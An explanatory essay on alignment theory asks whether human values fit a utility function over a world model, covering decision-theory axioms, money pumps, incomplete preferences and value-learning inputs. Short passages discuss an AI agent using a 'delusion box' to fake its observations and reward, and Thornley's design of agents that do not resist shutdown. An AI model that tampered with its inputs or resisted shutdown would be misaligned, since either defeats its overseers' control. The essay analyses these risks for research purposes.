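# Can human values be represented as a utility function over an abstract world model?

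## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers in the field often treat a person's values as a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each way the world might be, with higher numbers for the ways the person prefers. In this view, the function's inputs are the people, things and situations in that person's simplified understanding of the world, and a machine could in principle learn the function by studying the person. Economics, decision theory and machine learning each contributed a part of this view, and each part has critics.

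Suppose Martin's friend Dana moved to another continent twenty years ago, and the two have lost touch. Martin wants her to be happy, but he will never learn whether she is. The wish is clear enough to him, though he couldn't describe the physical state that her happiness consists in (which neurons fire, and in what pattern). *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), an essay on what an AI would have to learn to learn someone's values, discusses wishes of this sort, such as the hope that a person missing for ten years is living happily somewhere.

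A preference relation is one person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from a single relation, A ≼ B, which holds when the person considers B at least as preferable as A. He strictly prefers B if A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, and he is indifferent if both hold. For example, Martin strictly prefers a world in which Dana is happy to an otherwise similar one in which she is not, but he may be indifferent about which city she is happy in.

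A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that a person prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Martin's function gives 0 to Dana being miserable, 3 to her being content and 4 to her thriving. A stranger asks Martin for a reference that would win Dana a demanding new job. Martin believes that she is content in her current job and that she would be as likely to thrive as to be miserable in the new one. Writing the reference has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and declining has 3, so the function represents Martin's preferences only if he prefers to decline. Martin won't find out how things turned out, but this doesn't change the calculation, because the function assigns numbers to how Dana fares.

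A reward function instead assigns a number to each step of experience, and these numbers are added up over time to rank courses of action. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function over Martin's experience could give a high number to the minute in which he reads a cheerful letter from Dana. No letter will come, so his total is the same whether she is happy or not. A reward function becomes more like a utility function if the designer lets rewards depend on more than the current step. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, treats the two as interchangeable for theoretical purposes as long as both can depend on the whole history, though he notes that rewards in reinforcement learning typically depend only on states.

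Martin's world model is his internal representation of what exists and how it changes, which he uses to predict the results of actions. It is abstract because it groups many detailed physical states under a few higher-level variables. "Dana is happy" is one such variable, and an enormous number of arrangements of the molecules in her brain would make it true. It is also a latent variable, meaning that Martin never observes it directly and has to infer it. When the two still met, he inferred it from her face and voice, and he could have been wrong, because people sometimes smile when they are miserable.

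The ontology of a world model is the set of things and properties that it has variables for. Martin's includes people, moods, jobs and friendships. A machine that predicts the world better than Martin does might have variables for the chemistry of Dana's brain but none that closely matches "happy". Charlie Steiner (2019) makes this point in *The AI is the model*, using his own wish to go to the gym as an example. He argues that "wanting" and "gym" both belong to a more abstract description than the one an AI would use for its best predictions, so what he wants is not any specific state in the AI's terms.

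*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) contains a compact mathematical version of the picture. Let X be the set of possible world states. The paper models what humans care about as a finite list of attributes L₁, …, Lₙ, each of them a function from world states to real numbers, and writes human value as

f(x) = U(L₁(x), L₂(x), …, Lₙ(x)),

where U is continuous and strictly increasing, so that more of any attribute is better when the others stay fixed. For Martin, one attribute is Dana's happiness. The formula divides his concern into two parts, and he has a very different grip on each. U weighs Dana's happiness against the other things he cares about, and he could say something about those trade-offs if pressed. The attribute itself, a function from the complete physical state of the world to how happy Dana is, he could not begin to write down. The paper studies imperfect targets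 that share the attributes with the human and differ only in the weighing. A machine that acts for Martin would need both parts.

### Three meanings of "represented"

An as-if representation is a utility function that reproduces a person's choices, with no claim about how the person makes them. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage defended this reading in 1948, writing that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility" (quoted in Moscati, 2023, *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*). Moscati explains that a theorist who reads the model this way can stay agnostic about the mechanism, or even regard it as a fiction, as long as the model accounts for the choices.

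A psychological representation is a utility function that someone claims matches something the mind computes. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend this stronger reading for economics, arguing that preferences and utilities are real but not directly observable, just as electrons are in physics. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, offers a specific candidate based on the value function from reinforcement learning, which is the reward an agent can expect to collect from a given state onwards. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that encode the brain's own value function, largely through the good or bad feeling attached to them. This is a claim about what happens in Martin's brain, so psychologists could find it false even if it predicted everything he did.

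A specification is a utility function offered as the right target for an AI system to pursue on a person's behalf. This is the sense that matters most in alignment. Shah calls the project of learning such a function from human behaviour "ambitious value learning". It is ambitious because it aims to do more than imitate people. A system that pursued the function more capably than people can would serve them better than they could serve themselves.

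A function can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. Suppose that nothing Martin does ever affects Dana. A utility function with no term for her then reproduces all his choices, so it succeeds as an as-if representation. But it fails as a specification, because a machine that maximised it and could affect Dana would wreck her life for a trivial gain elsewhere.

Or suppose Martin sends a card to Dana's last known address every December, purely out of habit. A utility function that gives weight to Dana's happiness predicts the card, but it would be wrong to conclude that Martin weighs her happiness when he sends it.

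An accurate account of Martin's mind could also be the wrong thing to give a machine. Perhaps he envies Dana a little, and part of him would enjoy hearing that her career had collapsed. The envy belongs in the psychological representation, but he would not want anyone to act on it. Sotala's example of an addict who desires a drug, and also desires not to desire it, has the same structure.

Finally, Martin might decide after long thought how to weigh Dana's happiness against his other concerns. That weighing could be a good specification even though he has never computed it before and does not live up to it. Some people object that humans contradict themselves too often to have a true utility function. In the discussion beneath Shah's post, one commenter relied on the possibility that a good specification can differ from how a person behaves, and replied that one could rank all possible sequences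 of actions, take the best, and construct a function for which that sequence is optimal. This meets the objection from inconsistent behaviour, but it assumes that a ranking of the sequences exists, and another participant doubted that "best" has a clear meaning here apart from somebody's fallible judgment.

Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret their theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a choice (a psychological reading), while the revealed preference theory popular among economists identifies preferences with choices or dispositions to choose (a behavioural reading). Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the psychological reading is better for describing people but that normative uses of the theory need the behavioural one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology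 and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the behavioural reading even for those who want everyday psychological explanations of choice.

The disagreement matters here because it can affect whether a person meets the requirements of utility theory. One requirement is that preferences be complete, meaning that for any two options, the person must prefer one or be indifferent. If preferences are just choices, Martin meets this requirement automatically, since he will do something when he faces the two options. If they are judgments, he may not meet it, because he may have no view on how Dana's happiness compares with his brother's health.

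### The picture as six premises

The idea of values as a quantity to maximise comes from economics and decision theory, and reinforcement learning gave it a form that programs can run. Alignment researchers took it up because small errors in a goal written by hand can lead to bad results. Shah describes the hope that machine learning, which is good at finding the right hypothesis among very many, could learn the goal from data instead. The idea is still common in alignment research, where Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found utility maximisation, explicit or implicit, in 87% of the 94 papers they annotated for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*.

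In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the broader family of views "preferentist" and divide it into four theses: people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences; rational agency consists in maximising expected utility; an AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible; and a system aligned with many people should do the same for their aggregate preferences. Aggregation is a separate question with its own difficulties. For example, two people can rank every option identically while one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad, and their utility functions alone cannot show the difference. The subject here is the differences within one person: between Martin's goodwill and his envy, between what he does and what he endorses, and between Martin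 at thirty and at sixty.

For one person, the picture rests on six premises.

1. Definiteness: Martin's preferences are definite enough, and stable enough, to form an ordering. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a critical account, describes the usual assumption as a complete ordering over all possible outcomes that does not depend on context. The premise fails if Martin has no view about some trade-off until somebody asks, or if his answer depends on how they ask.

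2. Coherence: the ordering meets the axioms of utility theory. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that if he prefers Dana thriving to Dana content, and Dana content to Dana miserable, he also prefers Dana thriving to Dana miserable. Theorems guarantee a utility function once the axioms hold, but whether they hold of a given person is another matter.

3. Abstraction: the objects of the ordering are states of an abstract world model. Martin ranks situations such as "Dana is happy" and "Dana is lonely". He does not rank arrangements of molecules, and he is not ranking his own sensations either. The premise is in trouble if part of what he values is how a situation came about.

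4. Recovery: an observer can recover the function from evidence about Martin, such as his choices or his answers to questions. The obstacle is that people make mistakes. Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* states that an observer cannot infer both a person's values and his systematic errors from behaviour without further assumptions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues for a wider base of evidence, on the ground that values have a rational structure and one can infer some of them from others. If Martin cares about Dana out of loyalty to old friends, he probably cares about his other old friends too, and a bare list of utilities leaves that reason out.

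5. Transfer: someone can carry the function over to a better world model. A useful machine will predict the world better than Martin does, and it has to find what "Dana is happy" corresponds to in its own terms. For Wentworth, who regards human values as functions of latent variables, this is the main conceptual barrier to alignment. The same problem can arise inside one learner, because a change of model may leave the old function without meaning, an event that *Values*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, calls an ontological crisis.

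6. Model-based valuing: Martin's own valuing runs through his world model. He predicts what an action would lead to and values it for those results. The premise fails to the extent that habit, or a feeling left over from past experience, settles what he does with no prediction involved.

A specification requires the first five premises but not the sixth, model-based valuing, because a target may be right for Martin however his mind produces his choices. A psychological representation used as the basis for such a target requires all six, because it attributes the function to the workings of his mind. An as-if representation requires only that his choices be regular enough for some utility function to fit them.

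The premises are connected, though. If Martin posts the December card out of habit, the card is weaker evidence of what he wants for Dana, which makes recovery harder. The habit is not by itself an objection to a specification that gives weight to her happiness.

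## When preferences can be written as a utility function

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences have a utility function if and only if they satisfy four conditions, called axioms. The coherence premise is based on this theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to read expected utility theory. One can start with the utilities and treat the theory as advice about what to prefer, or start with the preferences and derive the utilities from them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the second approach, under which Martin's preferences must be orderly enough for numbers to summarise them, but he doesn't need to have those numbers in his head.

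### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. The lottery pL + (1−p)N leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. As before, L ≽ M means that the person finds L at least as preferable as M, and L ∼ M means that she is indifferent between them. The axioms below are in a form close to that in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022).

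- Completeness: for all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that pL + (1−p)N ∼ M. Nothing is so good or so bad that no probability can balance it.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every p above 0. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not change the ranking.

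Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining a coin toss before the lottery. If the coin lands heads, the person gets N whatever she chose. Her choice matters only if the coin lands tails, when she gets L or M, so she should choose as she would between L and M alone.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that

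L ≽ M exactly when Σ p_L(x) u(x) ≥ Σ p_M(x) u(x),

where p_L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x. The two sums are the expected utilities of L and M. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, while Savage later derived them from preferences too.

The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that if u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Martin's function gave 0 to Dana being miserable, 3 to her being content and 4 to her thriving. Dividing by 4 gives 0, 0.75 and 1, and adding 10 to these gives 10, 10.75 and 11. All three sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Saying that thriving is a third better than being content is meaningless, because adding a constant changes that ratio. Comparing the sizes of differences is meaningful, because the step from miserable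 to content is three times the step from content to thriving in every version.

The proof also contains a method for measuring utilities, called the standard gamble. Suppose Dana may end up in one of four places. She most wants to move back home and least wants a posting to a remote mining town. Staying where she is and moving to the coast are in between. We set u(home) = 1 and u(mining town) = 0, then ask her what chance of going home, with the mining town as the alternative, would be exactly as good as staying for certain. Continuity guarantees that there is an answer. If she says 70%, then u(staying) = 0.7. If she says 40% when asked the same question about the coast, then u(coast) = 0.4.

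A coin toss between home and the coast has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7, so the function predicts that she will be indifferent between the coin toss and staying, although nobody asked her to compare them. The prediction depends on independence, which lets her replace the coast in the coin toss with a gamble she considers equally good, a 40% chance of home. She then has home with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and the mining town with a probability of 0.3, which is the gamble she already judged equal to staying.

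Four numbers determine infinitely many comparisons, and a real person's answers could contradict any of those comparisons. The 0.7 also reflects Dana's attitude to risk. A more cautious person with the same tastes would want a better chance of home before giving up the certainty of staying, so the method would give staying a higher number.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In a common version, a person first chooses between A and B and then between C and D. The table gives the prizes in dollars.

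| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | 1 million | 5 million | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 million | 1 million |
| D | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk getting nothing when a million is certain. Many of the same people choose D over C because chances of 10% and 11% seem about the same and five million is a lot more than one.

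No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. If A is better than B, then u(1m) > 0.89 u(1m) + 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0), and subtracting 0.89 u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0).

If D is better than C, then 0.10 u(5m) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m) + 0.89 u(0), which simplifies to

0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m).

These contradict each other. The table shows why independence is the axiom that fails. A and B have the same prize in the first column, and so do C and D. Independence requires the person to ignore any part that two options share, which makes the choice between A and B the same as the choice between C and D.

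Some defenders of expected utility regard the pattern as a mistake, while some rival theories weaken independence to allow it. Others keep the axiom and redescribe the outcomes. Someone who chooses B and wins nothing has also given up a guaranteed million and may regret it. Winning nothing in B is then a different outcome from winning nothing in D, with a lower utility, and the contradiction disappears. This is a sensible account of regret, but it also makes the axiom harder to violate.

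### Money pumps

People do violate the axioms, so anyone who defends representing human values as a utility function needs a reason to think that people shouldn't violate them, or that a good specification of their values wouldn't. The usual reason is that violating the axioms makes people worse off. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article from the online reference work Arbital, argues this with an example about pizza toppings. Suppose a diner strictly prefers mushroom to pineapple, pineapple to onion, and onion to mushroom. The argument against her preferences, called a money pump, goes like this.

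1. Someone who strictly prefers one thing to another will pay some small amount, say a cent, to exchange the second for the first.
2. The diner's preferences stay the same from one trade to the next, and she makes each trade that she prefers, even if she knows the whole series in advance.
3. So if she starts with mushroom, she pays a cent to change it for onion, another to change the onion for pineapple, and a third to get the mushroom back.
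4. She now has the pizza she began with and three cents less. By her own standards this is worse than refusing every trade.
5. A rational person's preferences do not lead her into a loss that she could see coming and avoid.
6. So the diner's preferences are irrational.

The argument doesn't determine which topping she should like. According to Arbital, there are at least six consistent orderings of three toppings, and any of them would keep her from paying for a series of trades that returns her to the topping she started with.

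Alignment researchers often go further and cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the cited theorems and concluded that none of them shows this (Thornley, 2023, *There are no coherence theorems*). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain degrees of belief rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

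The remaining arguments for the axioms are money pumps, whose premises can be denied. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published one for each axiom in 2022. As Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume completeness, so the case for the axioms depends heavily on whether there is a good money pump for completeness.

### The dispute over incomplete preferences

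Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose a woman prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If she still prefers neither after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

Having to choose between two options does not give someone a preference between them, because she may choose arbitrarily. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that when someone has to choose repeatedly between options she cannot compare, she may reverse herself, and a machine that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversals as errors.

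In the money pump against her, she holds the egg and somebody offers her the album in exchange. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. Then somebody offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar, and she may accept that too. If she accepts both offers, she ends up a dollar poorer, even though she knew both in advance.

But she never had to make either trade. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she strictly disprefers to one she has already turned down. She can still trade the egg for the album, but she then refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

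Thornley proves that the policy never forces her to act against her own preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X and now must choose between Y and Z. The policy conflicts with her preferences only if it rules out Y, because she prefers X to Y, while her preferences rule out Z, because she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity she would then prefer X to both, so she would not have turned it down to reach this choice.

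The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that incomplete preferences are costly in another way (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023, *Why Not Subagents?*). Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier. In their example John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, and David prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair can stay stuck on mushroom although both of them like pepperoni better. (The two can also stand for two concerns within one person.)

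Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first change with some probability, and David gives up his on the second with some other probability. The probabilities are chosen to keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. The only net effect is that pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely, so John and David both gain. They argue that the same kind of contract is available whenever someone prefers one option to another and can compare neither with a third. If no three options are related in this way, a utility function already fits the preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the system has an incentive to complete them.

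In the discussion below *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley answered that the veto is only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences. Under an alternative he called the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of its utility functions and better on at least one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni, they will then accept the anchovy and get the improvement without a contract. If they can't see this, they will never know what they missed and will have no motive to change their preferences.

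Wentworth objected that people rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that the pair can treat the first trade as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy, and the pair would accept with probability p. Accepting the anchovy now then gives them a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and otherwise anchovy, and they can compare this lottery with mushroom. They choose whichever they prefer, and if they prefer neither, neither choice is dominated.

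Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes this defence in theorems. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans, discards those that are worse than some other plan, and avoids any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier. An agent that follows this rule never settles on a plan that is strictly worse than another available one, and the result also holds under uncertainty.

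A remaining worry was that the agent would come to act as though its preferences were complete, since each arbitrary choice commits it to something. Petersen compares this to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. A critic in the comments on Petersen's post suggested that under this rule the agent still completes its preferences, but does so entirely at the first step, when it settles on a plan.

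Thornley and Petersen seem to have the stronger argument about sure losses, because an agent that remembers what it turned down and thinks ahead can avoid them without complete preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer who knows which trades are likely might still benefit from completing a short-sighted agent's preferences. He also accepts that an agent with incomplete preferences may be indifferent to having them completed, so its preferences give it no reason to prevent this. This matters for his proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) to train AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they do not resist being shut down.

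The contract is also a weak guide to human values because its probabilities depend on how often each trade turns up, so the resulting ordering depends partly on the market for pizza. If Martin has no view on how Dana's happiness compares with his brother's health, a procedure like this could give him a ranking, but the ranking would be no evidence of what he valued. A commenter in the same discussion added that the argument assumes recurring, reversible trades, whereas many choices between things that are hard to compare, such as how to live one's life, are irreversible.

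### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Under Thornley's policy, whether the woman will accept the egg minus a dollar depends on whether she once turned down the full egg. A utility function over only what she currently holds therefore cannot represent her behaviour. Her behaviour can be represented by a utility function over her whole history, but so can any other behaviour.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction. For any agent, suppose we know its policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then collects 1 at every step, and any other policy collects less, so the agent maximises U. We can also define utility over complete histories, giving 1 to the history that the agent's behaviour produces and 0 to every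 other.

If utility is defined over whole histories, the diner who pays three cents to get her own pizza back is a perfect maximiser. Her utility function assigns 1 to the history in which she does this and 0 to the histories in which she keeps her money. Someone who flips a light switch at random intervals all day also maximises a utility function of this kind.

This is compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. As Shah explains, most of their axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who sees one definite history follow another never sees a choice between lotteries. The remaining axioms require only a consistent ranking of histories, and we can always construct one by putting the history that happened at the top. Thornley's claim that a utility function over eggs and albums can't represent a woman with a gap between them is also compatible with some function over complete histories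 matching everything she does.

The philosopher James Dreier had raised a closely related problem in *Rational Preference* (1996). Suppose someone chooses mushroom over pineapple, pineapple over onion and onion over mushroom. She can say that pineapple when the alternative was mushroom is a different outcome from pineapple when the alternative was onion. If she may divide outcomes this finely, no series of choices can show that her preferences are intransitive. The redescription of the Allais choices also divided outcomes more finely, but it did so by regret, which people plausibly care about.

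Some critics accept the construction but think Shah draws too much from it. Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but incomplete, because it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that a real agent has particular preferences and beliefs, and that coherence constrains its behaviour given those. This seems right. If the diner cares only about pizza and money, she can't justify the three cents she lost by saying she enjoys trading in circles. But the constraint then depends partly on what she cares about, which can't be derived from the theorem.

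### A parallel in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have argued over a similar construction called "consequentializing". A consequentialist theory judges an act by the value of its outcome. Other theories contain rules that seem not to fit this approach, such as a rule against breaking a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. Dreier suggested in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that this difference may not be fundamental. A defender of the rule can count the broken promise as part of the outcome and rank outcomes from the point of view of the person acting. From that point of view, a world in which the person breaks their own promise is worse than one in which two strangers break theirs.

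Douglas Portmore generalized this in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007). His method ranks outcomes by whatever the rival theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right. The new theory permits and forbids the same acts as the old one but may explain why differently, much as an as-if representation can match a person's choices without matching their reasons.

Campbell Brown objected in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that if every theory could be converted by this recipe, consequentialism would have no content. He therefore defined consequentialism precisely, requiring a single ranking of outcomes for all agents, and showed that some theories do not fit the definition. The promise rule is an example. Martin has to rank the world where two strangers break their promises above the world where he breaks his own. A bystander who could prevent either, but not both, may reasonably rank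 them the other way round, so no single ranking works for both Martin and the bystander.

This restriction is not a problem when representing one person's values, since Martin's utility function only has to apply to Martin. We can still use Brown's method, which was to state first what the ranking had to look like and then ask which theories fitted it.

How much it means to say that Martin has a utility function depends on what the function takes as input. If its inputs are the variables of his world model at a single moment, such as whether Dana is happy and how much money he has, the claim is strong. It excludes paying to cycle through the same options, and it excludes caring whether he kept a promise, unless his model has a variable for that. If the inputs are complete histories with no further limit, the claim excludes nothing and would be just as true of someone with no values at all.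 Many restrictions fall between these two, but whoever proposes one has to commit to it before looking at what Martin does. Someone who adds a variable every time a choice doesn't fit will end up with a function over complete histories.

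## What a utility function over a world model takes as its input

The theorems of utility theory assume a set of outcomes without specifying what an outcome is. Martin's utility function could therefore assign numbers to his observations, to complete physical states of the world, to the latent variables of his world model, or to propositions (statements that can be true or false). Any of these could describe a single moment or a whole history.

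### Observations

If Martin's utility depended only on what he saw and heard, cheerful letters from Dana would be as good as her happiness. He could get the same utility by forging the letters himself.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2011) explains why an artificial agent of this kind would settle for fake observations. The argument comes from the AI researchers Ring and Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Suppose the agent wants reward, which it observes at each step as a number from 0 to 1. With the box, it can see a reward of 1 at every step, while without using the box it averages 0.6. If P is the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, trying to use the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most 0.6P + (1−P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in every world that has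 no box. Using the box is better whenever P is above about 0.71, and the agent can raise P by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

His solution came from thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he used his mental model to judge that they were reasonably happy. He therefore has a reason to avoid delusions about them. He can still enjoy a film because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his model of the real world.

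A model-based utility function works in two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given the history h of its actions and observations. It then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states. For Martin, one such state is whether Dana is happy. The history has to include actions as well as observations. If Martin forges a letter from Dana, he remembers forging it, so the letter tells him nothing about how she is.

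Hibbard tested the idea in a toy world with three yes-or-no variables that follow a fixed rule, with a 1% chance of deviating from it at each step. The agent observes two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. He proved that once the agent has learned the correct model, it will leave its observations alone, because overwriting them would make its guesses less accurate.

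The proof covers one small example, and Hibbard acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class of agents. He also points out that in a perfectly predictable world, the agent would stop valuing new observations once it had an accurate model.

Another difficulty is that the designer has to describe the input before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and "healthy", and it may find nothing. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard observes that a self-driving car's model of roads and pedestrians covers only a small part of what its passengers know, so designers can pick out the variables they care about. He expects future systems to learn models more complex than any human's, and picking out John Smith's health would then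 require translating between models.

### Complete physical states

A function over physical states avoids the problem of fakes, because a forged letter changes some paper and ink but not Dana's brain. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski rejects a version of this view that he calls "reductive utility". Under reductive utility, a possible world is roughly a physical configuration of the universe, utility is a function from such worlds to numbers, and a computer could calculate this function to any desired accuracy.

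In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth objects to using physical states as the input because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. A medieval farmer who wanted his daughter to recover from a fever had no opinion about configurations of particles. If his utility function took physical states as inputs, every revolution in physics would have replaced those inputs, even though people went on wanting their children to get well.

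A defender can reply that the complete physical state determines whether the daughter is well, so the farmer's values depend on it whether he knows this or not. Wentworth agrees that values are in principle a function of the low-level state. But as Demski puts it, if the universe is made of quarks and someone values beauty and consciousness, the utility function must contain a beauty-detector and a consciousness-detector. In the formula f(x) = U(L₁(x), …, Lₙ(x)), the attributes L₁ to Lₙ are these detectors. Physical states could therefore serve as inputs for specifying the farmer's values if someone could build the detectors, but they are not plausibly what he consulted when he worried about his daughter.

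### Latent variables of the person's own model

Wentworth argues that the utility function's inputs are latent variables, using an idealised agent as a stand-in for a human. The agent's world model is a causal network, a set of variables connected by arrows from causes to effects. Most of these variables are latent. The agent considers what would happen if it took each available action and chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

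A real person couldn't compute every variable in such a network, so Wentworth has the agent evaluate variables only when it needs them, which programmers call lazy evaluation. A short program can define an infinite list and compute only the entries it needs, and a finite mind could store a model of a very large world in the same way.

The agent can also evaluate its utility lazily. If its utility is a sum, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + …, with one term for each variable, and its decision affects only X₃, it can compare the options by f₃(X₃) alone. This explains how Martin can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai whom he has never thought about. His utility function has a term for the stranger's happiness, but none of his decisions has ever required him to calculate it.

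The argument about inputs then goes as follows.

1. Martin wants Dana to be happy, and evidence that she is happy would not satisfy him if it were false.
2. More data from his senses would not always settle the matter, since a smile can hide misery.
3. The things he cares about are high-level things such as people, trees and cars.
4. Unobserved, high-level things enter his thinking as latent variables in his world model, so these variables are the inputs to his utility function.
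5. His model may be wrong, and some of its variables may correspond to nothing in the world.
6. So before anyone can say whether the world satisfies his values, they need a rule for what each variable corresponds to, if anything.

Wentworth illustrates the first step with an AI that learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. If a genocide is taking place in one world but the pictures don't show it, the person will rank that world as though there were no genocide. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures do show mass graves, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. The AI has learned a function of the person's estimates of the worlds, but the person cares about the worlds themselves.

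In the fifth step, Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy, and believing that they are would not be enough. But there are no ghosts, so it is unclear what an AI should do for this person. Wentworth concludes that talk of values "actually being satisfied" outside the model is a type error. In programming, a type error occurs when an operation receives the wrong kind of input, such as a square root function being given a word. On his account, a human world model can process "ghosts are happy", but the physical world cannot.

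This argument seems right about ghosts but too strong as a general claim. Wentworth himself says that "tree" picks out a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise it, because examining one tree tells you something about others. If "Dana is happy" is like "tree", then Martin's wish can come true or not in the ordinary sense. Programmers often fix a type error by converting the input into the right type. Martin needs a similar conversion, and the argument shows that the utility function doesn't supply it.

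One reviewer of the essay objected that it neglects how people's models change as they learn. The reviewer proposes attaching utility to a coarse model that never changes, and requiring a mapping from the states of every detailed theory the person might come to believe to the states of the coarse model. Martin could then learn neuroscience without changing what he wants for Dana. This only works if the coarse model is never mistaken, and the example of the person who believes in ghosts shows how it could be.

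### Propositions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in which beliefs and desires are both about propositions that describe states of affairs. An agent named Martin, for example, assigns both a probability and a desirability to "It will rain on Saturday" and to "Martin buys a car". Acts are propositions that Martin has the power to make true.

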